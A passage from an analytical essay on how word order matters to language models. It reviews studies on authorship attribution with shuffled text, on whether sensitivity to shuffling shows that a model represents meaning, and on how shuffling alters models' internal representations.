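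This compares ready-made features and does not measure what word order contributes. Each language model produced hundreds or thousands of numbers per essay, far too many to learn from reliably with 65 examples, and averaging over all tokens may have hidden the few that matter. The list of 145 words also had an advantage because Mosteller and Wallace chose it for these two authors.

### Using the order of function words

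The arrangement of function words can also help identify an author. *Authorship Attribution Through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2015) represents each author's writing as a network of function words. An arrow from "of" to "the" shows how strongly the author tends to write "the" shortly after "of".

To compute the arrows, the method finds pairs of function words that are a short distance apart in each sentence. A pair d places apart adds α^(d−1) to the arrow from its first word to its second, where α is below 1, so closer pairs count for more. In "the end of the road", with α = 0.75, "of" comes directly before the second "the" and adds 1 to the arrow from "of" to "the". The first "the" is two places before "of", which adds 0.75 to the arrow from "the" to "of", and three places before the second "the", which adds about 0.56 to the arrow from "the" to itself.

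Shuffling the phrase into "road the the of end" keeps the word counts the same but changes the network. The arrow from "of" to "the" disappears, and the weight of the arrow from "the" to "of" increases to 1.75.

The method then rescales the weights of the arrows leaving each word so that they add up to 1. The weights are then probabilities of moving from one function word to the next, which makes each network a Markov chain. To attribute a text, the method uses relative entropy to compare the text's chain with each author's, and picks the author whose chain differs least. Segarra and colleagues found that these networks were more accurate than function-word frequencies, and that combining the two was more accurate still. The arrangement of function words evidently contains some information about authors that the words' frequencies lack.

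### Removing kinds of words

Another way to divide up style is to keep only one kind of word. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, from October 2025, did this with eight authors. For each author, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 643,000 tokens from all but one of the author's books. They then attributed the withheld book to the author whose model had the lowest loss on it. They repeated this with ten random choices of books and training samples. On intact text, every attribution was correct.

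The test involves more than subject matter because two of the authors wrote books that share a world and many characters. L. Frank Baum wrote the early Oz books, and Ruth Plumly Thompson continued the series. The method still told their books apart. It also attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, in agreement with earlier scholarship, and correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each of them.

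The researchers then retrained the models on three altered versions of the books. They replaced every function word with a placeholder in the first, every content word with a placeholder in the second, and every word with its part of speech in the third, so that "the dirty lamp" became something like "determiner adjective noun". The table shows which authors' own books still had a reliably lower loss than other people's, using the cut-off of p < 0.001 that fits the paper's totals.

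| Author | Content words only | Function words only | Parts of speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | yes | no | yes |
| Baum | yes | yes | no |
| Dickens | yes | no | yes |
| Fitzgerald | yes | yes | no |
| Melville | no | no | no |
| Thompson | no | yes | no |
| Twain | yes | yes | no |
| Wells | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

With the more usual cut-off of p < 0.05, the totals would be 7, 6 and 4. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant. No one kind of word reliably identifies every author. Austen is recognisable from content words but not reliably from function words. The reverse is true of Thompson, perhaps because she shared so much of her subject matter with Baum.

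A sequence of parts of speech contains both their order and how often each occurs, so the part-of-speech result isn't quite the share of style that comes from arrangement. The function-word version also contains word order, which adjacency networks use.

The rule for when to stop training may also have made the part-of-speech result too low. The researchers trained each model until its loss fell to 3.0, and they report using the same method for the altered books. Reaching that loss on ordinary text takes some learning, but a common set of part-of-speech tags has only 36 members, so a model that guessed among them at random would already have a loss of ln 36, or about 3.6. If training stopped at 3.0, these models may have learned little about how each author builds a sentence.

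An older study, *What constitutes “style” in authorship attribution?* (Sundararajan and Woodard, 2018), gives a better idea of how well syntax alone can identify an author. Sundararajan and Woodard used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree, removed the words, and estimated how often each author used each grammatical rule, such as building a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. They attributed a text to the author whose rule frequencies made its trees most probable. For comparison, they also tested trees with the words put back and a model that predicts each character from the few before it.

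| Test | Authors | Syntax only | Syntax and words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and posts | 674 | 27.7% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Newspaper articles on a new topic | 13 | 24.1% | 26.6% | 70.4% |
| Book reviews, after training on articles | 13 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 69.8% |

Syntax alone was far less accurate than characters in every test. Yet its 27.7% accuracy with 674 candidates was far above the roughly 0.15% expected from guessing, even though the texts in that set averaged only 73 words. Sundararajan and Woodard also warn against concluding that syntax is useless. A text contains many more character sequences than grammatical rules, which gives the character model more evidence. That model also picks up some information about word order, since its short sequences can run across the boundary between two words.

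They also masked certain kinds of words, and the effect of masking names depended on the test. Masking proper nouns lowered the character model's accuracy on film reviews from 64.8% to 58.4%, but raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3% when the test articles were on a new topic. Names and other topic words help to identify an author who keeps writing about the same things, but they reduce accuracy when the subject changes.

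### Shuffling whole novels

In their 2022 conference paper *One word to rule them all*, Eder and Šeļa shuffled entire novels. They used the collection of 100 English novels by 33 authors from which Hicke and Mimno later took their authorship set, so the two studies are unusually comparable.

Eder and Šeļa used GloVe, an algorithm that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. To get a vector for a whole novel, they inserted a made-up word, different for each novel, at random points in the text. GloVe then learned a vector for it from its neighbours, as it would for any other word. They call these made-up words sponges because the words soak up their surroundings. They trained an SVM on one novel by each author and tested whether it could correctly attribute each author's other two.

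The best versions had a median accuracy of about 93%, slightly better than a baseline that used the frequencies of common words. When Eder and Šeļa shuffled the words of the novels and trained new vectors, accuracy stayed at the same level. The vectors of ordinary words became meaningless, since "breakfast" no longer occurred near "table", but the sponges could still be used to identify who wrote each novel. Accuracy was still 81% when they replaced all but the 500 most frequent words with a filler.

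They conclude that word frequencies drive the signal of authorship and that word order is negligible for attribution. The first claim is well supported for whole novels, but the second goes too far because the method could hardly have used word order. A word inserted at random places has a random sample of the novel's vocabulary as its neighbours, whether or not the novel is in its original order, so its vector depends mainly on how often the novel uses each word. Shuffling made no difference, which is close to what one would expect from this design, much as it is for an SVM on word counts. A method that did use order might have attributed some of the remaining 7% correctly.

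### Shuffling short passages by Eliot and Woolf

The experiment by Sarfati and colleagues is closer to the one on novels, because it used short passages and a large language model.

1. They cut Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into chunks of equal length, typically between 8 and 128 tokens. A chunk could start and end anywhere, even in the middle of a word.
2. They ran each chunk through Llama 3.2 1B, a model from Meta with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, without any fine-tuning.
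3. After each layer, they kept only the vector of the last token. Because of the causal mask, this is the only token that can draw on the whole chunk.
4. They reduced each vector to the 64 directions along which the vectors varied most.
5. They trained a linear SVM as a probe on 70% of the chunks and tested it on the other 30%.

On intact text, the probe was more than 90% accurate for long chunks and deep layers. It did much worse on very short chunks and in the first layers, where the last token's vector still mostly represents that token. Three other small models, from Google, Qwen and Hugging Face, showed the same pattern.

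The shuffling test used blocks of 1, 4 or 32 tokens and covered every combination of block sizes for the two authors.

| | Eliot, single tokens | Eliot, blocks of 4 | Eliot, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolf, single tokens | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Woolf, blocks of 4 | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Woolf, blocks of 32 | 100% | 99% | 92% |

Only the diagonal, where both authors have the same block size, is evidence about style. In the other cells, the probe can succeed by detecting how thoroughly a chunk is shuffled. If Eliot's chunks are all fully shuffled and Woolf's are nearly intact, a probe that detects disorder gets a perfect score without using any information about either writer, and it would do equally well with Eliot on both sides. In a May 2025 preprint, Sarfati and colleagues noted that sets of chunks with different block sizes are perfectly separable, so word order does affect the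 model's representation of a text.

Each cell probably had its own probe, trained on text with the same shuffling as the test. The paper doesn't state this, but the numbers rule out a single probe for all the cells. A single probe would classify a certain share of Eliot's chunks correctly at each block size, and likewise for Woolf's, so each cell would be the average of one Eliot share and one Woolf share. The 97% and 95% on the diagonal would then have the same sum as the two cells that combine single tokens with blocks of 4, because both pairs average the same four shares. The sums are 192 and 200.

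The 97% shows that a probe can still separate two novels using Llama's vectors when the input is scrambled, even though Llama was trained on normal text. It does not measure reliance on order. Because the probe was trained on shuffled chunks, the design is closer to a test of order information.

Accuracy on the diagonal rises from 92% to 97% as the shuffle becomes finer. It would be odd if destroying more of the order really made an author easier to recognise, and without error ranges it is hard to know how seriously to take the rise. The comparison also has no result for intact text, and Sarfati and colleagues give neither the chunk length nor the layer for these figures. If the chunks had 64 tokens, for example, a block size of 32 would at most swap the two halves, leaving them nearly intact.

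They conclude that the stylistic signature may depend on vocabulary as well as structure. But the probe may have told the texts apart by their content rather than their style. The training and test chunks came from the same two novels, one about a weaver in an English village and the other about a society hostess in London. Names such as "Silas" and "Clarissa" survive a shuffle, at least in pieces, as do words such as "loom" and "omnibus". A word-counting SVM on the same chunks would have shown how much of the 97% needs a language model, but they didn't include one.

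Sarfati and colleagues offer two arguments that their probes detect more than topic. First, in a test with 13 novels, a small neural network identified the correct novel 75% of the time, and its errors were much more common between novels by the same author. It confused Woolf's two novels at a rate of 44.8% and Melville's at 6.6%, compared with 2.1% for novels by different authors. Second, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, including guilt, sailing and marriage. A linear probe could tell the two models' texts apart, and subject matter is a less likely explanation because the topics were the same.

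Both results come from unshuffled text, so they support the claim that the vectors contain something like style but can't show that it survives shuffling. The probe might use style and names on intact chunks and only names on shuffled ones. Shuffling the GPT texts would have been a much better test than shuffling Eliot and Woolf.

Another of their results suggests that subject matter does play a part. They trained a probe to separate Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French, and it was 79% accurate. On English translations, it was 82% accurate. Translation replaces nearly every word and changes much of the word order, so the probe must have used something that survives translation. That could include tone or narrative manner, but plot and setting are obvious candidates.

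### Why the results differ

The studies vary in at least four ways that could change how much shuffling matters.

| Study | Candidates | Length of test text | Test text from an unfamiliar book? | Training on shuffled text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Mimno | 27 authors | one sentence | yes | no |
| Sarfati and colleagues | 2 novels | up to about 128 tokens | no | yes, for the probe |
| Eder and Šeļa | 33 authors | whole novel | yes | yes |

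How much word order can help depends on the length of the text. Suppose each word adds a little evidence about which of two authors wrote the text. The total evidence grows with the number of words n, while its random variation grows only with the square root of n. If r is the average evidence per word divided by its standard deviation, the accuracy is roughly Φ(r√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses invented values, r = 0.10 for word counts alone and r = 0.14 for counts and order together.

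| Words in the text | Counts alone | Counts and order | Gain from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 76% | 7 points |
| 100 | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| 400 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 2 points |
| 2,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |

Word order contributes the same amount per word in every row, but the gain in accuracy disappears once the counts alone are enough. Because of this ceiling effect, success on shuffled novels is weak evidence about sentences. Real evidence builds up more slowly than the formula implies, because a word that occurs once in a text is likely to occur again. Eder and Šeļa found signs of the dependence on length in their experiment. Accuracy fell when they used rarer words as sponges, which sampled less of each novel.

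The number of candidates also affects accuracy. A method that chose correctly between the true author and any one rival 97% of the time would pick the true author from 27 candidates only 45% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. They aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a method could score 97% on Eliot against Woolf and much lower on a task like Hicke and Mimno's.

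When a model knows a book, the names and recurring objects in it help with a task even after the text is shuffled. Hicke and Mimno ran their shuffling test on withheld novels, so the model could not rely on familiarity with the books.

The remaining difference is that the classifiers in the Eliot and Woolf experiment and in Eder and Šeļa's study were trained on shuffled text before the test, while Flan-T5 XL was not. There is some reason to think this difference is important. Length can't explain why shuffling was harmless in the Eliot and Woolf experiment, because the passages were short. Having few candidates or familiar books can't explain it for Eder and Šeļa, who had 33 authors and tested the SVM on novels it hadn't been trained on. This isn't proof, because the two results could have different causes, and the sponges made little use of order anyway. But it fits the results on other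 tasks, where training on shuffled text often recovered much of the lost accuracy.

None of these studies measures how much the arrangement of words adds to word counts in a short passage from an unfamiliar book. Adjacency networks and the syntax-only models show that arrangement differs between authors, but word counts may already reflect much of that difference. Hicke and Mimno's collection would allow a direct test of the effect of passage length, because each withheld novel has at least 675 suitable sentences, enough for 42 groups of 16. The retraining experiment, which has not been done, could train models on intact and shuffled passages of 1, 4 and 16 sentences. If word order matters mainly when there is little text, the gap between the two kinds of model should shrink as the passages get longer.

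## Whether sensitivity to word order shows that a model represents meaning

"The doctor advised the president" and "the president advised the doctor" contain the same words but describe different events. To represent their meanings, a model must carry some information about word order. One can use this fact to argue that a model represents meaning if shuffling hurts its performance, or that it doesn't if shuffling has little effect.

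The indifference argument applies to models whose answers hardly change on shuffled text:

1. The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words.
2. A model that represents the meaning will therefore give different answers when the words are in random order.
3. This model gives much the same answers.
4. So it doesn't represent the meaning.

The damage argument applies to models that do much worse on shuffled text:

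1. Shuffling keeps the words of a sentence but destroys its meaning.
2. This model does much worse on shuffled text.
3. So it was using something that shuffling destroys.
4. What it was using is the meaning.

Step 2 of the indifference argument is too strong. If the question is whether the sentence mentions a politician, the answer is yes for both sentences and every shuffle of them, so even a reader who understood both perfectly would seem indifferent to word order. The argument works only for questions whose answers depend on word order, such as "Who gave the advice?"

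The weak step in the damage argument is the last one, because shuffling destroys more than meaning. "Advised the the president doctor" isn't English, so a model can fail on it because the text is unfamiliar, even if the model never kept track of who advised whom.

Three imaginary systems each have to name the adviser in the two original sentences and then in shuffled versions of them, where each correct answer is the same as for the original. The first system always answers "the doctor". The second does the same but gives no answer if the text looks disordered. The third is a competent reader, who has to guess when the words are in random order.

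| System | Two original sentences | Shuffled versions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "the doctor" | 50% | 50% | none |
| Answers "the doctor" unless the text looks disordered | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Competent reader | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The reader and the system that checks for disorder both lose 50 points, but only the reader can identify who gave the advice. Their scores on the original pair show this difference, because the two sentences in that pair have different right answers but are both ordinary English.

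### How much the words reveal about their order

Anyone who gets the words "chef", "chopped", "onion", "the" and "the" in random order will guess that the chef chopped the onion, so word order is redundant here. In "the doctor advised the president", word order is needed to tell who advised whom, because either could plausibly advise the other.

Whitammer and colleagues, who used GPT-2 to repair BERT's shuffled test sentences, also measured this redundancy directly. They treated the order of the seven tokens before a word as unknown and had GPT-2 score all 5,040 possible orders. The true order was the most probable one 83% of the time. GPT-2 then predicted the next token by averaging over the orders:

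p(next token | bag) = Σ p(order | bag) × p(next token | order)

The sum includes all the orders, and each probability also depends on the intact text further back. GPT-2's prediction was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it had the true order. When all orders counted equally, it was right 14.3% of the time. The text came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so memorised phrases may have made the order easier to infer.

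Redundancy explains why BERT did almost as well on repaired sentences as on intact ones. Whitammer and colleagues calculate that the words alone account for at least 95% of BERT's accuracy on the entailment tasks in GLUE and 94% on film reviews. A model that scores equally well on shuffled and intact text may therefore be inferring the order from the words, which takes considerable knowledge of English. Its scores would look like those of a model that never uses order.

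The words don't always reveal the order, though. In one Wikipedia sentence, an essay by Mao Zedong furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In GPT-2's preferred arrangement of the same words, an essay by Marx and Lenin furthered a thesis of Mao's, which is grammatical but historically wrong. Three people also rated 250 of these rearranged Wikipedia sentences, which had no punctuation. They judged more than half of those with fewer than 20 words to be similar or identical in meaning to the original, but the share fell sharply for longer sentences.

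For the two sentences about the doctor and the president, the repair method would presumably produce the same sentence from either one, and be wrong half the time. The indifference argument is therefore sound for such cases. A model that names the same adviser in both sentences isn't using their meaning to answer, and redundancy can't explain the error.

(All of this applies to English. Whitammer and colleagues expect different results in languages with freer word order, such as Russian.)

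### UnNatural Language Inference

The best-known case for the indifference argument is *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), which appeared when BERT and related models scored close to humans on language-understanding benchmarks. The paper started from a view common among linguists, that understanding a sentence requires knowing its syntax. On that view, if the models understood language as well as their scores suggested, they should have been sensitive to word order.

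The researchers fine-tuned several models on intact MNLI, whose three labels are entailment, contradiction and neither. They then made 100 shuffles of each test example, with no word in its original place. A model that treated the shuffled examples as meaningless might have answered "neither" every time, or divided its answers evenly among the three labels. The large version of RoBERTa followed neither pattern, and for 98.7% of the examples it gave the right label to at least one shuffle.

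That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a system guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts. RoBERTa's average accuracy on the shuffles is more informative. For examples it had labelled correctly when intact, it gave the right label to 70.7% of the shuffles on average, whereas a bag-of-words classifier would score 100%. When the examples it originally got wrong are included, the results imply that RoBERTa labelled about 67% of all the shuffles correctly, compared with 90.6% of the intact examples. Shuffling therefore lowered its accuracy by about 23 percentage points, so someone could have used these results, a standard example of indifference to word order, for the damage argument.

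The study also compared RoBERTa with people. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and were right 58% and 38% of the time. RoBERTa was right about all 200, but only because the researchers had picked pairs that it labelled correctly. The test shows that these shuffled pairs are hard for people, but it can't show that RoBERTa is better than people at labelling shuffled pairs in general.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models of the time did not "know syntax" in a fully systematic and humanlike way. Their results more strongly support the claim that a high score on the MNLI benchmark doesn't require much syntax. The models did seem to have some grammatical knowledge. RoBERTa was more likely to label a shuffled example correctly if its words were next to the parts of speech they usually appear beside, such as a noun beside an adjective.

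RoBERTa usually assigned high confidence to its labels for shuffled text, whereas a person who understood language would hesitate. A defender of the indifference argument can cite this overconfidence, and it is a real fault. But neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar input of any kind, so it is weak evidence about how RoBERTa processes normal sentences.

### Shuffled working in mathematics and code

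Shuffling can also have little effect on much larger models. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, the May 2026 study that scrambled models' written working, is the clearest recent example. Each model had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is" (or, for programming problems, start writing the code) straight after the altered working, so it had no room to solve the problem again. The table gives the study's results for AIME 2025 mathematics problems and competitive programming problems.

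| Task and model | Intact working | Words shuffled | Random words | No working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, OLMo (32 billion parameters) | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 91.3% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek (671 billion) | 88.7% | 89.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Code, OLMo | 55.9% | 0.3% | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Code, GPT-OSS | 50.3% | 31.1% | 21.3% | 21.8% |
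| Code, DeepSeek | 63.5% | 27.2% | 20.6% | 0% |

(The article's prose puts the highest mathematics score with random words at 2.67%, but its results include 3.33% for GPT-OSS.)

In mathematics, putting the words in random order did not measurably reduce OLMo's or DeepSeek's accuracy, but the shuffled text still contained the answer. When the researchers masked the answer but kept the working in order, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. It fell to zero when they masked all digits.

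Adding a false answer three times as often as the true one did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy on shuffled working, so the model was not simply choosing the most frequent answer. But it could still find the answer without following the argument. A more demanding test would both mask the answer and shuffle the words, so that the model had to reconstruct a step of the calculation.

The programming results show why one shouldn't infer a general indifference to word order from the mathematics results. OLMo was as accurate on shuffled mathematics as on intact mathematics, which, by the indifference argument, would mean that it has no use for word order. But with shuffled working for code, it solved almost nothing and did worse than with no working at all. The difference comes from the task, because the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number that shuffling leaves intact, while a program's instructions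 must be in the right order.

### Explaining scrambled idioms

A model can also have access to the meaning of an expression without being able to put its parts in order. To test this, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, January 2026) introduced OrderProbe, a benchmark of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One Chinese example, whose characters mean "topple", "state", "topple" and "city", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty.

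A four-character idiom has up to 23 scrambled versions, because four different characters can be arranged in 24 orders. Twelve models had to restore the original order and explain the idiom's meaning in one line. Idioms suit this test better than sentences because an idiom has only one acceptable order, while a scrambled sentence often has several.

Without examples or step-by-step prompting, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. Choosing at random among the other orders would succeed about 4% of the time. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The models did worst on Korean, averaging 5.7%, barely better than guessing. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the script, since Korean syllables, unlike Chinese characters, often have no meaning of their own.

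They conclude that models often explain an expression correctly but fail to restore it. When explaining one scrambled version of the beauty idiom, DeepSeek-V3 gave the conventional meaning, while Qwen-3-8B wrongly described cities and states falling to an enemy.

It's harder to tell how often the explanations were right, because Kang and colleagues scored them by their similarity to reference definitions. The models averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the explanations were correct. The effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning is stronger evidence that restoring word order and explaining meaning are separate abilities. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of restoring expressions from 20% to 62%, but its score for meaning only rose from 0.47 to 0.48.

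OrderProbe counts against step 2 of the indifference argument, because a model may give the right meaning for several orders of the same characters. But Kang and colleagues removed expressions whose characters could also form another conventional expression, so the characters alone are enough to identify the idiom and recall its definition. Nobody could recall the meaning of "the president advised the doctor" this way, because it depends on how the words combine. The models tested were also well behind the best of December 2026, and newer ones may restore many more expressions.

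### Sensitivity to disorder

The damage argument is hard to reconcile with an experiment near the end of *UnNatural Language Inference*. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again, adding a training term that rewarded it for giving the three labels equal probability when the input was shuffled. Its accuracy on intact MNLI hardly changed, going from 90.5% to 90.8%. But the share of examples for which it labeled at least one shuffle correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. That is close to the one third we would expect if the model gave nearly every shuffled example the same label.

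The retrained RoBERTa is far more sensitive to shuffling, but nothing suggests that it understands intact sentences any better. It resembles the imaginary system that answers "the doctor" unless the text looks disordered. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) applied the method more directly by training models to label shuffled text as invalid, which also made the models much more sensitive to word order. A model can evidently learn to detect disorder separately from learning to understand sentences.

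The reverse control makes text strange without changing the order of its words. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) put pieces of arithmetic between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition, the models had to ignore the arithmetic and answer a question about the sentence. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did significantly worse than on the clean sentences. A drop in comprehension therefore doesn't have to come from the loss of word order.

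It is also possible to change the order and keep the meaning. "The president was advised by the doctor" describes the same event as "the doctor advised the president". Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, made changes of this kind to the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave them to 23 models. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6 points, compared with 7.7 points when they replaced words with synonyms. (They infer that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract linguistic knowledge. Some of the synonyms were poor, though. One of them turned Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities", which would puzzle a psychologist too.)

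Grammatical rearrangements caused only a small loss, as one would expect if models represent meaning. This rules out the idea that any change to the original order does serious damage. But the rearranged questions were still normal English, so the result fits equally well with the view that shuffling hurts mainly because it produces unfamiliar text.

In terms of probability, the size of the drop supports the claim that a model represents meaning only if

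P(drop | represents meaning) > P(drop | doesn't represent meaning)

A large language model's score is likely to drop on fully shuffled text whether or not the model represents meaning, so the drop is weak evidence that it does. A reversal, such as changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog", is more informative because the new sentence contains no disorder for a model to detect.

### Who did what to whom

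The experiment by Papadimitriou and colleagues on the chef and the onion is such a test. They trained probes to tell subjects from objects using BERT's vectors for 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from ordinary sentences, and did the same for GPT-2. Most nouns in ordinary text have the role one would guess from the word alone, so a probe can be very accurate overall without using word order. They therefore looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles, such as an onion that does the chopping.

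When the subject and object of a sentence were swapped, the probes were still accurate in the higher layers. The words alone can't explain this accuracy.

They also trained and tested probes on sentences in which each word had moved by at most two places. Accuracy stayed high for nouns in their expected roles but fell almost to chance for nouns in unexpected ones, so a noun's approximate position was not enough to determine its role. This partly supports the damage argument, because shuffling removed role information that BERT can use in normal text.

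The grammatical subject of a sentence isn't always the one who acts. In "the president was advised by the doctor", the president is the subject, but the doctor gives the advice. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon represent these roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences about events such as a man giving milk to a woman, in 12 constructions, and gave each construction a second version with the two people swapped. Either person could plausibly be the giver, so the words alone didn't reveal the roles.

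Across the models' vectors as a whole, roles had less influence than grammatical construction. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to find any part of the vectors that showed whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, against 50% for guessing. The best layer of GPT-2 did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were in the test.

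BERT's attention gave a much clearer result. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, which each calculate their own attention weights. A classifier using the weights of just one head could tell 79% of the time whether the roles matched. In that head, attention from the verb was stronger to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. For comparison, about 70% of the people in the study rated sentences with the same roles as more alike than sentences with reversed roles, although that isn't quite the same task.

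Denning and colleagues conclude that language models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' representations less than they influence people's judgements. They tested attention heads only in BERT, since a causal model's attention can't look ahead. They also used simple linear classifiers, which could miss information in a more complicated form. A head that carries information about roles may also have no effect on what the model does.

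Activation patching tests for such effects. The researcher runs a model on two texts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applied this to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In one text, a linguist will see a student, and the student will be seen by the (blank). The other text had an actor in place of the linguist. Copying the right vector switched the answer between "linguist" and "actor". The vector that had this effect was at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

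This traces how the noun reaches the answer, but OLMo-2 could answer without representing who saw whom. The second sentence mentions the student, so the linguist is the only person left to fill the blank. A better prompt would be "The doctor advised the president. The one who gave the advice was the", because its second sentence names neither person and swapping the two nouns changes the right answer.

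Direct questions are the simplest test for newer models. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked them about nested sentences, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers mail. Each implausible sentence had the same structure as a plausible one. With one or two levels of nesting, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds. From the third level on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and by the sixth the average gap was over 9 points. Overall accuracy had by then fallen from about 80% to between 24% and 52%. The models apparently used grammar while they could and relied more on plausibility when the structure became too complicated. (On questions about the consequences of an action, plausibility made them less accurate.)

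Emura and Sugawara found a similar shift in simpler sentences. They asked questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" about a sentence in which the cocktail blends the bartender. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were right nearly every time, even when they also had to solve the arithmetic between the words. GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell in most constructions when it had to do both. People showed the same tendency. Among 14 participants, adding sums lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% on implausible sentences and from 95% to 82% on plausible ones.

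The researchers excluded models and constructions with low accuracy on clean sentences, so the near-perfect scores don't show that every model can handle every reversal. But o3-mini and o4-mini couldn't have scored so well from the words alone, since the words suggest the wrong answer. They must have used word order to work out who did what, at least in these constructions.

If a model demonstrably uses word order to assign roles, shuffling must remove that information, so some of the damage is probably a loss of meaning, as a defender of the damage argument could reasonably say. But the evidence that the model represents roles comes from the reversals. The shuffled score adds little to it, because it doesn't show how many of the lost points came from missing information about who advised whom and how many from the unfamiliar text.

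## What shuffling does inside a model

Besides comparing a model's answers to intact and shuffled text, researchers can compare its internal values at each layer. Hicke and Mimno's claim about representations of style is about these values.

### Matching words before and after a shuffle

Hessel and Schofield, who fine-tuned BERT on shuffled text, also looked inside versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. They took 800 sentences, 100 from each of eight GLUE tasks, and ran each one through the models intact and in 32 random orders.

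Their first measure, token identifiability, tests whether a word's vector can still be matched to the same word after a shuffle. Between "the movie was great" and "movie the great was" there are 16 possible pairs of tokens. An algorithm pairs off the tokens so that the total similarity of their vectors is as high as possible. Then

token identifiability = share of pairs that join the same word / share expected from random vectors

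If two of the four pairs join the same word, the share is 50%. Random vectors would average 25%, so the identifiability is 2. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and the maximum for a sentence of n different tokens is n.

The second measure, self-attention distance, compares the weights that a token gives to the other tokens before and after the shuffle. Hessel and Schofield put the shuffled weights back into the original order and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two lists of weights, p and q:

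JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(j) log₂(p(j) / m(j)) + ½ Σ q(j) log₂(q(j) / m(j))

where m is the average of p and q. Identical lists have a divergence of 0, and lists with no overlap have a divergence of 1. If "bit" gives "dog", "bit" and "man" weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in one version and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the other, the divergence is only 0.036. Dividing the average over all tokens by the average for randomly rearranged weights gives a scale on which 1 again means no better than chance.

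In both models, identifiability fell and attention distance rose in the later layers, so those layers are more sensitive to word order. The match was still far better than chance, with identifiability at roughly 16 or higher in every layer. Attention heads in the same layer differed a lot, and some hardly changed when the text was shuffled.

Hessel and Schofield conclude that the representations of shuffled text clearly resemble those of intact text, which is true in a limited sense. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of the original embedding persists through the network. To count as a match, the vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" only has to be more like the vector for "dog" in "the man bit the dog" than like those for "man" or "bit". Every word could be matched correctly even if one "dog" vector encoded that the dog bites and the other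 that it is bitten.

Units within a layer also react differently to shuffling, which averages over the whole layer can hide. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* examined both ordinary neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's values as many features, few of them active at once. It found that shuffling mostly leaves the same units associated with each language. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the sets of units before and after shuffling often overlapped by more than 0.7, where 1 means identical sets. For several languages in the Latin alphabet, the overlap was lower among the sparse features but not among the neurons. One likely reason is that the letters alone identify Thai, while telling Latin-script languages apart may take sequences of words.

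### Comparing models by their distances

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) is the broadest recent study of shuffling and internal values. Wu and Khosla asked how similarly different language models organise the same sentences, and what happens to that similarity when one model gets altered text.

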